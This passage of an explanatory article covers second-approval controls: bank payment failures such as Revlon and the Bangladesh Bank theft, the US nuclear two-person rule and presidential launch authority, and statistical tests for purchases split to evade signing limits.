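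Citibank sent Revlon's lenders about $894 million of its own money, roughly 115 times the interest it meant to pay. According to Midpage (2022), a legal research site, the bank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back, but recovered only about $385 million. The other lenders argued that Revlon owed them exactly those sums, and a judge agreed in 2021 that they could keep the money, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in 2022 (Midpage, 2022). Shibu (2025), in *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, says recovering most of the money took two years of legal action.

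The approvers were checking settings that were hard to understand. If the release screen had shown the total about to leave the bank, anyone who knew the interest was $7.8 million could have stopped the payment without understanding the software.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

Citigroup's error in April 2024 was much larger but did much less harm. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times investigation carried by the Irish Times, traces it to four payments totaling $280 for a customer's account in Brazil. A sanctions screen had blocked the payments in mid-March. Staff soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system.

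The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros. The employee failed to delete them, and a second official who checked the transaction missed the mistake.

The two employees approved the credit for processing at the start of the next business day. Nobody seems to have used the overnight wait to check the transaction again. Ninety minutes after the credit posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left Citigroup.

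The third employee may have been no more careful than the other two. An extra $81 trillion is much easier to see in a balance than in a field full of zeros. Making the checker retype the amount might not have helped, because the checker would have had to delete the same zeros on the same backup screen.

According to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), the bank said it couldn't have executed a payment of that size and that other controls would have stopped the money leaving. This is believable, since $81 trillion was more than 500 times the bank's market value. Almost any hard limit on the backup screen would also have stopped the entry at once. The Irish Times reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, and 13 the year before. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the money. Banks don't have to report these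 to regulators, so nobody can say how often their second approvers miss errors of this size.

### Punjab National Bank, where one person filled both roles

Revlon and the $81 trillion credit were honest mistakes, unlike the case described in *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (Narayan, 2018). In February 2018, Punjab National Bank, India's second-largest state-owned lender, disclosed a $1.77 billion fraud at one of its Mumbai branches. The fraud involved letters of undertaking, which are guarantees that persuade other banks to lend to a customer. The branch sent them over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment orders and other financial messages.

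The bank required one person to send each message and another to approve it. Investigators allege that a deputy manager, in some cases with a junior colleague, filled both roles. Reuters (2018) reported at least 150 fraudulent letters over about seven years. A senior executive told Reuters that staff did each other's work when the branch was busy. Choice's director had worried about the same thing in a small office. A system's record of two approvals doesn't prove that two people made them.

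The letters should still have appeared in the bank's books. But the messaging system wasn't connected to the ledger, so staff had to copy each message into the ledger by hand, and nobody copied these. An external auditor told Reuters that auditors couldn't have detected the fraud because it was off the books.

An audit that started from the ledger would have missed letters that were never entered in it, but one that started from the list of messages sent would have found them. The banks that had lent money against the letters had records of them, so asking those banks what guarantees they held would also have revealed them. Reconciliation needs two records, and the people under review shouldn't control both.

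The bank also didn't enforce its own practice of rotating staff, and the deputy manager stayed at the branch from 2010 to 2017. According to the bank, the fraud came to light in January 2018, after he had retired, when the companies asked for new letters. The new staff wanted security for the guarantees, and the companies objected that they had never had to provide any. A new employee who asks routine questions can be a better check than an approver who has worked alongside the same colleague for years.

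India's central bank wrote to banks in August 2016 to warn them about weaknesses in their messaging systems, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. Police alleged that senior officials at Punjab National Bank later misled the central bank about how they handled the system, according to the International Chamber of Commerce.

After the fraud, the government told all state-owned banks to connect their messaging systems to their ledgers, as Jha reported in the Business Standard. This was probably the most useful fix, because an automatic ledger entry doesn't depend on the person who wants to hide the transaction. Punjab National Bank also restricted who could start a message, according to The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case*. That would do less to stop a dishonest officer who already had the right to send one.

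### Bangladesh Bank, where the orders looked genuine

In February 2016, intruders who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank used them to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to pay out $951 million from the central bank's account there. Das and Spicer, who investigated the theft for Reuters, describe how the New York Fed handled the orders.

Intruders in Bangladesh Bank's system sent 35 payment orders to the New York Fed over about four hours on a Thursday, and the Fed rejected all of them because they were incorrectly formatted. The intruders corrected the format and sent 35 again, and five went through automatically, for a total of $101 million. The orders carried valid SWIFT authentication, which confirmed that they came from Bangladesh Bank's system but not that anyone at the bank wanted the payments. This was a common-cause failure, because once intruders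 control the system in which people enter and approve orders, every approval recorded there is worthless.

The orders were unusual in ways that were visible from outside that system. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions in the previous eight months, about 36 a month, so a month's worth had arrived in one morning. None of the 285 had gone to an individual, but most of the new ones did. But the New York Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment request. Its reviews focused on money laundering and sanctions, and it considered its clients mainly responsible for preventing unauthorized transfers, according to Fortune (2016).

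A manual review stopped the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million. Staff had flagged several of them for a sanctions check. Reuters found that the strongest alarm came from the word "Jupiter" in the address of a Philippine bank branch. Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions, both unrelated to the theft. A person familiar with the New York Fed's handling of the case called it a "total fluke". The New York Fed denied making missteps and declined to answer Reuters' questions, so this part of the account relies largely on unnamed sources.

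Four of the five paid orders also contained the word "Jupiter", but the New York Fed found it in them only after sending the money.

Staff in New York sent questions to Dhaka, but the Bangladeshi weekend had begun and the intruders had stopped messages from getting through. Bangladesh Bank's staff learned of the theft on Saturday and emailed New York, but employees there read that address only on weekdays. The New York Fed didn't say it had alerted the other banks until Monday evening, New York time. One bank had already sent back $20 million because the order misspelled the recipient's name. The other $81 million had gone to accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared into casinos.

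### What reconciliation and delay add

Reconciliation can catch errors that approvers miss because it shows what an order did, whereas approvers judge whether the order looks right. This is how someone at Citigroup found in 90 minutes an error that two people had missed on the screen. The Revlon error also came to light within a day, but by then many lenders considered the money theirs. Reconciliation prevents a loss only if the organization can still reverse the payment when it finds the error.

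A delay can provide that time, and for most payments it is cheap. At an interest rate of 5% a year, holding $440,000 for a day costs about $60. If a one-day hold exposed every theft, it would pay for itself when more than about one in 7,300 payments of that size was fraudulent. If it exposed only half of thefts, it would pay for itself above about one in 3,700. For a payment with a known date, such as a property closing, the company can avoid this cost by entering the order a day early.

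Holding payments for a day helps only if someone checks them before they leave. Citibank's staff might not have found the Revlon error during a one-day hold, because a payment that hasn't left doesn't appear on a bank statement. They would have needed a list of pending payments, with totals, and someone to compare the $894 million with the $7.8 million the bank expected to send.

Holding every payment would annoy suppliers and staff, so the hold should apply where thefts and errors are likely, such as on first payments to new accounts and on orders that take a customer well past its usual number or total for the day. The second kind of hold is a cumulative limit that pauses an order instead of refusing it. At Bangladesh Bank, a pause after the fifth order of the day would have let through five orders, as many as the New York Fed paid. Holding first payments to individuals would have caught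 most of the 35 orders, including the four that cost $81 million.

Thieves often claim that a payment is urgent, so an exception for urgent payments needs its own check, such as a phone call to a known number where someone will be there to answer. After the theft, the New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, a source told Das and Spicer.

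## Requiring two people for nuclear weapons

A company can let one person send small payments because it can survive losing one now and then. The smallest possible failure with nuclear weapons involves a whole weapon, so the US armed forces base their two-person rule on the possible consequences and apply it even to a routine inspection.

The break-even formula gives the same answer. Suppose a second technician adds $500 to the cost of each task and would stop half of disastrous acts, and that a disaster would cost $100 billion, leaving aside the deaths. The second technician is worth the money if more than one task in 100 million would otherwise end in disaster. Nobody can show that a lone technician's rate of disaster is lower than that, because it would take hundreds of millions of tasks to find out.

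### What both people have to know

The U.S. Air Force calls its rule the Two-Person Concept. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) said the rule was meant to stop a lone person from carrying out an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or certain critical parts. That covers mistakes as well as sabotage. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* instead defines the concept as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

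The wording has since become more modest. In the instruction that replaced the 2013 one, the U.S. Air Force (2020) aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone person to do these things. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) likewise defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it won't happen.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires both members of a two-person team to understand the safety and security requirements and to be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand. If one technician connects a cable and the other has never learned where it goes, the second can't catch a mistake. The Air Force's 2013 instruction also required both to pass a personnel screening, finish safety training and be assigned to the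 task. Anyone who didn't qualify, such as an outside electrician, could enter only with a full two-person team as escort.

The Air Force counted a violation whenever a lone person in a restricted zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not anything happened. But a member of a larger team could use a lavatory inside the zone alone, as long as it gave no access to the weapon and the others knew where that person was. A company that counted violations this way would report every day that one clerk held both passwords for the bank's website, even if no money was missing.

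The two-person rule has an exception for weapons whose safety rules authorize one person to act alone. The Department of Defense's *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) mentioned flying on alert as an example. The Air Force's 2013 instruction barred people with only interim certification from piloting a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, which implies that a fully certified pilot could fly one.

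The Defense Department tells units to add people beyond the required two only if the operation needs them. This fits Sagan's warning that any extra person might be an insider. But an insider in a pair has to get past the other technician. If one technician in 200 would help an attacker, the chance that both members of a pair would is 1 in 40,000, provided they have no connection with each other.

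### What stands behind the two people

The armed forces don't rely on the two-person rule alone, because two friends, or two people under the same threat, might act together. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, calls the rule the most important aspect of procedural security and describes the other safeguards around it.

Before assigning someone to nuclear duties, officials investigate the person's background for a security clearance, review medical and personnel records, verify qualifications and hold an interview. They then reassess the person periodically, since someone who was reliable at 25 may be in debt or ill at 30. The Air Force also barred two newcomers with interim certification from forming a team.

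Fences and guards limit who can get near a weapon. The area inside includes no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. Guards who control the entrance cannot serve as the second person for someone inside.

A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a panel while nobody was working on the component, though a seal can't stop them from doing so. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires a two-person team to inspect the seals on launch equipment at each change of crew, or every 24 hours if the crew hasn't changed. If all the seals on a component are broken or in doubt, a team must keep continuous control of it until someone restores them. The 2013 instruction also required that different people store and install the seals, which is ordinary segregation of duties.

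A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Missile crews receive their code from outside, along with the launch order, so two officers who agreed to fire a missile without orders would still lack the code. The Air Force also forbids any individual, courier team or installation team to hold a combination of codes that could enable or launch a weapon.

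The Defense Department bars anyone briefed on ways to bypass a weapon's protections from serving on a two-person team with access to a weapon. A company could similarly bar the employee who tests its payment system for weaknesses from approving payments.

| Safeguard | What it adds to the second person | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Fewer people who would try to misuse a weapon | Someone who changes between assessments |
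| Guarded zones | Fewer people who can get near | An insider with permission to enter |
| Seals | Evidence of access while nobody was watching | Damage done before the next inspection |
| Coded locks | A barrier to two people who conspire | Anyone who obtains the code |
| Another launch crew | Someone elsewhere who can block a launch | An order that both crews wrongly believe |

### How a Minuteman crew checks an order

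The Minuteman III is the US land-based nuclear missile. Two officers in an underground control center monitor a group of these missiles, whose silos are some distance away.

When an order arrives, both officers must authenticate it before they send any command to enable or launch. They compare a code in the order with one in a sealed packet, kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. To launch, the two officers then turn separate keys at the same moment. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, explains that American silos enforce the rule physically by placing the keys too far apart for one person to turn both. His example is the now-retired Titan II missile.

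The two officers don't both have to be awake all the time. One may sleep on duty unless conditions make an unauthorized act easier, for example if:

- the container with the authentication codes is unlocked and the codes are inside;
- someone may have compromised the launch codes;
- the heavy blast door that protects the control center is unsecured;
- only one control center can monitor the missiles.

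When any of these applies, both officers must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act. A visitor also normally triggers the requirement, though a lone visiting commander doesn't if the commander is certified and knows neither the current unlock codes nor the studies of unauthorized launch. The Air Force sensibly relaxes the second officer's duty while the other safeguards hold and restores it as soon as one fails.

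A second crew's ability to block a launch matters at least as much as the second key. Normally, at least two control centers in a squadron must be able to monitor each missile and block its launch. If only one center sends a launch command, a timer delays the launch for at least 30 minutes so that the other crews can notice the command and block it. The delay works like the one-day hold on a bank payment, except that someone is on duty to check. If a missile could receive a launch command and no other center can monitor it and block its launch, technicians must lock it in a safe position.

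### Origins in the 1950s and 1960s

In the first years after the Second World War, the United States generally stored the nuclear core of a bomb separately from the rest, so a person alone with the bomb didn't have a complete weapon. From the later 1950s, the armed forces received sealed weapons with the core inside, and they kept many of them on bombers and missiles that were ready to launch. A lone guard or pilot could then have access to everything needed for a nuclear explosion.

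In 1960, the Defense Department wrote its standards for preventing accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied crews would use in a war. The locks complemented the two-person rule, because a few American guards might not have been able to stop an allied force determined to take a weapon.

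The rules have changed little since then. The 1996 version of the Department of Defense's general rules has nearly the same sentence about two authorized people as the current manual. In the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, official Deborah Rosenblum said the underlying standards had not changed substantively since 1960.

The 2024 revision changed them, mainly because new weapon systems depend more on software. The department now aims to prevent unauthorized access by "physical or digital means". Two technicians can watch each other install a software update, but neither can see malicious code in it, so they may install it correctly and still put the code into the system.

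### What counts as an emergency

Under the 2013 Air Force instruction, one person could act alone if an emergency posed an immediate threat to people or to a weapon's security. If a truck carrying a weapon caught fire, for example, one person could use an extinguisher without waiting for a partner.

The instruction then added, "War plan exercises are not considered emergencies." The Air Force gave no reason there, but there are good ones. People do in a crisis what they have practiced, and crew members who rehearsed without a partner would learn to manage without one. An exercise would also be good cover for a saboteur, because unusual activity near the weapons looks normal then.

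The Defense Department's definition of an emergency is broader and includes a shortage of people or equipment caused by an accident, a hostile act or combat. To limit the risk, the department keeps some rules in force during an emergency, so in practice one person may protect a weapon but never use it. Nobody may fire a weapon or release it for use without a valid, authenticated order, and US forces must keep custody until an order permits a transfer to an ally. A crew may drop a weapon from an aircraft in trouble, but only under a plan written beforehand.

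Under the missile rules, safety rules apply during war, and a commander who deviates from a specific rule must report it as soon as practical. An organization that writes emergency powers into its authority matrix could copy this approach and name the few acts that no one may do alone, even in an emergency.

### Six warheads that nobody noticed

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under its wing, and nobody on board knew. The bomber was supposed to deliver 12 cruise missiles with dummy warheads for retirement, but handlers had taken six with real warheads out of storage. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

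The Air Force's investigation found that people had skipped checks at one stage after another:

1. Staff at the storage site didn't examine all the missiles before moving them.
2. The crews that towed and loaded the missiles didn't inspect them as required.
3. The control center for munitions didn't look up the missiles' status in its database.
4. The bomber's navigator inspected the missiles under only one wing, where the warheads were dummies.

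If each of these four checks had independently missed one error in ten, all four would have missed the same error only once in 10,000 times. But the checks weren't independent. They all failed because everyone believed the missiles were harmless, which made this a common-cause failure. The same belief undermined the two-person rule, because people follow that rule when they think they are handling a nuclear weapon. Hardly anyone was alone with the missiles while moving them, but that didn't help, because the crews didn't think they were moving nuclear weapons.

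The two-person rule therefore depends on an earlier check of what the object is. Current missile rules require reliable ways of telling real warheads from training ones. For flight tests, the Defense Department has staff inspect each test assembly's seals and markings and also measure its radiation, which doesn't depend on what the last crew believed.

The Air Force revised its handling rules the following January. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it blamed shortcomings in oversight, barred bases from storing nuclear and non-nuclear munitions together, and wanted one person to be both the officer accountable for the munitions and their custodian. Combining those roles goes against segregation of duties, but the Air Force presumably thought it was better to have one officer clearly responsible for every warhead than two who might each rely on the other.

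Missile crews have also broken the rules. In 2013 the Air Force punished officers in two cases for leaving the blast door open while one of them slept, a combination the rules forbid. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, claimed that commanders in the 1960s and 1970s had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied that such a code was ever used. If Blair was right, the locks gave little protection, because the people they were meant to restrain knew the code.

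### Why the president can act alone

The two-person rule doesn't apply to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Defense Department's 2024 instruction calls the president "the sole authority" for that decision. It defines deliberate unauthorized use partly as a detonation that the president hasn't authorized, so a detonation the president orders is authorized by definition. The safeguards described so far keep everyone else from acting without the president, but they were never meant to check the president's judgment.

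IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*, which draws on the Congressional Research Service, describes how a US president orders a nuclear launch. The president uses a personal code to prove their identity, and the military transmits the order. Advisers may object, but the president doesn't need their approval. Military personnel must refuse an unlawful order, but no senior officer has a formal veto.

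In April 2026, a former CIA officer claimed that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had blocked President Trump from using the nuclear codes. The White House called the claim false, and nobody has produced evidence for it.

The officers who receive an order check that it is genuine. In the 1970s, the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked, while training to launch missiles, how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

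The war with Iran revived the argument in 2026. On April 7 Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) argued that an officer's refusal is a poor safeguard because a determined president can fire the officer and find another. It called for consultation with senior cabinet members and congressional leaders before a strike, where possible. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. The case for a permanent rule is stronger if it doesn't depend on one president's character, since the procedure would be the same under any other president.

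Defenders of the current system argue that it allows a quick decision in a crisis. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to cross between Russia and the United States. The president would have only part of that time to decide, because the military must first assess the warning and afterwards send out and carry out the order. If a second person had to agree, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing that person or cutting their phone line. Under the handbook's "always/never" principle, weapons must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. A second veto makes "never" easier to ensure and "always" harder, just as a second approver in a company stops more bad purchases but also refuses more good ones.

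This argument is strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike, which a president could usually discuss for hours or days beforehand. Supporters of the present policy could reply that allies rely on the threat that the United States might use nuclear weapons first, and that requiring a vote in Congress would make that threat less believable.

Bills in Congress focus on first use. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in January 2025. According to *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, the bill had 26 co-sponsors in the House and 7 in the Senate but no hearings. *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*, a Resistbot petition supporting the bill, says that no Republican has co-sponsored it, so it has little chance of passing soon.

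Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the bill's main provisions. The bill would bar spending federal money on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies.

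This amounts to a second approval on a question of fact. The president would still decide whether to retaliate, but two other people would have to agree that a strike had occurred. The wording may cause trouble if enemy missiles are in the air but haven't landed, because the two officials might not be able to say that a strike had occurred. The Los Angeles Times article proposes an exception for a truly imminent nuclear attack, which avoids this problem but requires someone to judge what is imminent.

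Choosing the second person is also difficult. The president can fire the secretary of defense, so an unwilling secretary could lose the job before the confirmation was due. The president can't fire leaders of Congress, and they may see the matter differently, which makes them better approvers by the standards companies apply to payments. They are also harder to reach at 3 a.m. and would have to judge secret intelligence at short notice. A separate proposal, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require additional certification before a strike in certain situations, according to IBTimes UK.

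### How much the safety record proves

No unauthorized launch or detonation of an American nuclear weapon is publicly known. If such events happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 66 years since 1960 would be about 4%. If they happened once every 50 years, the chance would be about 27%. The record therefore makes a rate of once every 20 years unlikely, but it can't rule out once every 50 years, which would still be far too often.

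The record also doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the two-person rule. The United States has used it alongside screening, guards and seals, and later coded locks, so nobody can tell how well any one of them would have worked alone. The Defense Department layers these measures to avoid single points of failure, and it describes the result only as "acceptable assurance". For component malfunctions, by contrast, it sets numerical limits, such as one premature detonation in a billion warhead lifetimes under normal conditions. Engineers can test a switch thousands of times to support a figure like that, but they can't test a technician's loyalty that way.

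Reports of violations are probably better evidence than 66 years without a detonation, which is a single result. Because the Air Force counts opportunities to tamper, it can learn from a broken procedure long before anyone exploits it. A base that reports ten violations a year gives its commanders something to study. A low count can also mean that people have stopped reporting, so inspectors need to look for violations themselves.

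The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) sets out a process for studying weapons already in service, identifying ways someone might launch one without authority, and finding countermeasures.

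## Finding and closing the ways around a limit

A signing limit is easier to evade than the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, because the person it restricts usually has a say in the amount, category and date of the transaction. Nobody can divide a warhead to avoid needing a second person. But evading a signing limit leaves traces, and an organization with decent purchasing records can find many of them.

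### Seven ways round a limit

The examples below use the sample matrix, where a team leader's limit is $5,000 and a department head's is $50,000, or $25,000 for contracts longer than a year.

| Way round | Example | Trace in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A team leader buys $9,000 of desks in two orders of $4,500 | Similar orders close together |
| Lowering the estimate | The request says $4,900 for a repair that will probably cost $5,600 | Bills that regularly exceed the estimate |
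| Starting small | A $4,000 contract grows to $7,500 through later changes | Additions soon after signing |
| Choosing another category | A department head books a $30,000 three-year contract as an ordinary purchase | Descriptions that don't match the category |
| Claiming an emergency | A buyer who forgot to reorder stock calls the order urgent | One office with far more emergencies than the others |
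| Picking the approver | A buyer waits until a strict manager is on leave and asks the deputy | An approver who gets most of one buyer's requests and refuses none |
| Acting early | An office signs contracts the week before a stricter rule starts | A burst of contracts just before that date |

Splitting a purchase and lowering its estimated value can both keep it under a limit, but they can differ in cost and legality. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) gives an example from Colombia, where some government offices in 2019 had to use a more complex procedure for anything above $7,112. An office that wants something worth $7,250 can lower the estimate to $6,900 or sign two contracts for $4,000 each. Lowering the estimate may save money if the office makes do with less, while splitting costs $750 more than the original $7,250. Colombian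 law forbids splitting but not lowering the estimate.

A low estimate doesn't limit the final cost, though. In one dataset, about 13% of small contracts ended up costing more than the estimate. Colombian law lets an office enlarge a contract after signing it, by up to half its initial value. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026), a working paper on Colombian purchasing since 2011, found that 46.2% of the contracts that offices had kept just below the threshold for a full public tender later went above it.

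Claims of urgency are harder to judge. In July 2006 Italy sharply lowered the values below which public bodies could easily choose who bid for building work, but it kept the old €200,000 threshold for urgent or unforeseeable jobs. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) found that contracts labelled urgent or unforeseeable still bunched just below €200,000 after the change. This shows that officials were still adjusting the values, but somebody would have to read the files to find out whether the jobs were really urgent.

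Buyers can avoid a limit by acting before it takes effect. For four months before a presidential election, Colombian law bans most contracts awarded without competition. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that such contracts rose by 209% in the two weeks before the ban and fell by 95% during it. Small purchases, which the ban doesn't cover, rose by 18% during it, so some buying probably moved to that category. In Italy, public bodies that expected to lose the power to sign their own contracts also bought early, according to *Procurement Centralization in the EU* by Decarolis, Castellani and Rovigatti.

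### Counting purchases on either side of the limit

Splitting and lowering the estimate both cause bunching, which an organization can measure. Suppose a company requires a director's approval for purchases of $10,000 or more. From its purchases at other amounts, the company works out how many it would expect near the limit in a year, and compares that with what it finds:

| Amount | Expected | Found | Difference |
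|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 to $9,999 | 40 | 130 | 90 too many |
| $10,000 to $10,999 | 36 | 12 | 24 too few |

Chance is a poor explanation for these gaps, because a count that averages 40 normally varies by only about six in either direction.

If buyers had only trimmed purchases from just above the limit, the number missing there would equal the number of extra purchases below it. Trimming from that range can explain at most 24 of the 90 extra purchases, leaving at least 66 unexplained.

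Extra orders just under a $10,000 limit may come from buyers splitting larger purchases. For example, halving 33 purchases of about $19,000 would produce 66 orders of about $9,500. The company should then find about 33 fewer purchases than expected between $18,000 and $20,000. If none are missing there, buyers may have scaled down purchases of $11,000 or more to fit under the limit. Or suppliers who know the limit may be quoting $9,950 for jobs worth $8,000, in which case the company would find fewer orders than expected below $9,000.

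The shortfall can also be larger than the excess. At Colombia's higher threshold, Ivars and Olave Cruz found an excess of 27% just below it and a shortfall of 48% just above it, relative to the contracts of similar offices with a different threshold. They conclude that offices abandoned some purchases they couldn't get under the threshold. The American officials Carril studied also seemed mostly to buy less rather than split purchases. Splitting increases the excess and abandoning purchases increases the shortfall, so the two can be equal even if buyers did more than trim their purchases.

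The expected numbers are the weakest part of the test. The easiest way to estimate them is to draw a smooth curve through the counts further from the limit, but prices cluster at round figures, and many things cost $9,999 for reasons unrelated to anyone's signing limit. Where records go back far enough, a better comparison is the same range before the limit existed.

Palguta and Pertold (2015) tried both methods on Czech contracts in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, a draft of a study they later published. In July 2006 a reform introduced new thresholds, below which public bodies could choose which firms to invite. They found bunching below the thresholds with both methods, but the comparison with earlier years gave smaller estimates. Even so, the number of construction contracts in the last 250,000 koruna (about $12,500) below the threshold rose by 156%.

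Another check is whether the spike moves when the limit does, as it should if the limit caused it. Colombia ties its thresholds to the minimum wage, which has risen by between 3.5% and 23% each January in recent years. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the spike moved with the thresholds, leaving no excess at the previous year's figure. A company that raises its limit from $10,000 to $11,000 can look for the same shift a few months later.

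The sample needs to include every kind of purchase on both sides of the limit. At Colombia's lower threshold, Ivars and Olave Cruz found an excess of 60% below and a shortfall of 57% above, which suggests that estimates were lowered. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the missing purchases made up only 44% of the excess at national bodies and 31% at local ones. They note that above the threshold, some goods and all consulting contracts move to procedures that apply at any value. Leaving those procedures out of the sample overstates the number of missing purchases. Ivars and Olave Cruz studied only the three procedures that depend on value, so this may account for some of the disagreement.

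Results from small offices need more caution because an office that normally makes four purchases in the range will make eight or more by chance about one year in 20. If a company tests 50 honest offices of this size, it should expect two or three to look suspicious.

The test also doesn't show which purchases are the problem. About 40 of the company's 130 would have been there anyway. To find splits, someone has to match individual records. Ivars and Olave Cruz used a computer to look for contracts of the same type that the same office offered within seven days of each other, with similar durations and with values within 30% of each other. They call this method naive because an official can get past it by making one part much bigger than the other or by waiting a month.

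### Whether staying under the limit does harm

Researchers have run versions of this test in many countries, and they disagree about what it means when contracts pile up below a threshold.

The Czech study is the most worrying. Czech companies could then issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so an official could secretly own a bidding firm. The published version, *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), reports that the probability that a firm with hidden owners won was three times as high among manipulated contracts. In the draft, which covered more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010, these firms' prices for construction just below the threshold were 8.9 percentage points higher, relative to the official estimate, than those of firms with traceable owners.

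The threefold rise started from a low base. In construction it added about three contracts in every hundred, so most contracts below the thresholds still went to firms with known owners. The researchers think this figure understates the waste, since officials can also favor firms whose owners are known.

Another study looked at a reform that lowered a threshold and found that buyers avoided competition mainly by splitting contracts. The split contracts went more often to sellers associated with favoritism, and the work was slightly worse.

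Tas (2019), in *Bunching Below Thresholds to Manipulate Public Procurement*, tested each public authority in European Union data separately for bunching. Between 10% and 13% of them had a high probability of bunching, and these were much less likely to use competitive procedures. When an authority probably bunched, its contracts below the thresholds cost 18% to 28% more. That doesn't prove that bunching raised the prices, because a badly run authority might well both bunch and overpay. But the test is useful for deciding whom to audit, since roughly nine authorities in ten didn't stand out.

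Evidence from Italy points the other way. Coviello and colleagues studied 35,100 public works contracts from 2000 to 2005, when officials had more freedom to invite bidders for contracts below €200,000 and €300,000. Ministries and the road authority, whose heads the government appoints, kept many contracts just under these figures, but towns and provinces, whose leaders are elected, didn't.

Among the appointed bodies, manipulation cut the number of bidders by 5% at the lower threshold and 24% at the higher one, and the same firms won repeat contracts more often. But delays fell by 15% and 35%, and cost overruns by 17% and 35%. The researchers conclude that these officials were mostly avoiding rules that were too strict so they could rehire contractors who had done good work.

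Evidence from the 2006 reform supports them. The reform removed the reason to stay below €300,000, and appointed bodies stopped bunching there. Their delays then rose by 92% in the range where they used to bunch. However, the researchers' own model predicts better results both from honest officials and from officials who take bribes while choosing a good contractor, so shorter delays don't rule out corruption.

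In Colombia, the harm from manipulation depends on the threshold. Ivars and Olave Cruz, using about 120,000 contracts of national bodies from 2018 to March 2024, found almost no harm at the lower one, where neither the number of bidders nor the gap between the estimate and the final price changed. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño agree that manipulation barely affected the number of bidders there, but they find that the contracts went more often to an office's regular suppliers. Contracts just below the higher threshold drew 3.52 bidders on average, compared with 6.97 just above it, and their winning price was 4.6% below the estimate instead of 8.7%.

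| Study | Country and period | What staying below the threshold allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palguta and Pertold | Czech Republic, 2005–2010 | Officials choose whom to invite | More winners with hidden owners, at higher prices |
| Coviello and colleagues | Italy, 2000–2005 | Officials can more easily choose whom to invite | Fewer bidders, but shorter delays and smaller overruns |
| Ivars and Olave Cruz | Colombia, 2018–2024, national bodies | A simple auction that any firm may enter | Almost no harm at the lower threshold |
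| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño | Colombia, 2011–2026, all levels of government | Simple auction (lower threshold), or a shorter contest than a full tender (higher) | Half as many bidders at the higher threshold |
| Tas | European Union | Less competitive procedures | Higher prices at authorities that bunch |

As with the earlier studies of the US, Punjab and Hungary, part of the disagreement comes from what officials gained by keeping a contract under the threshold. Below Colombia's lower threshold, any firm can bid and the cheapest bid wins, so an official can't do much for a friend, whereas Czech officials could leave out every firm they didn't like.

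The outcomes that researchers could measure matter as much. The Czech data ended with the signed price, while the Italian data also covered what happened during the work. At Italy's €300,000 threshold, manipulation reduced winning bidders' discounts by 11%. A researcher with only the bidding records would have concluded that the manipulation was harmful.

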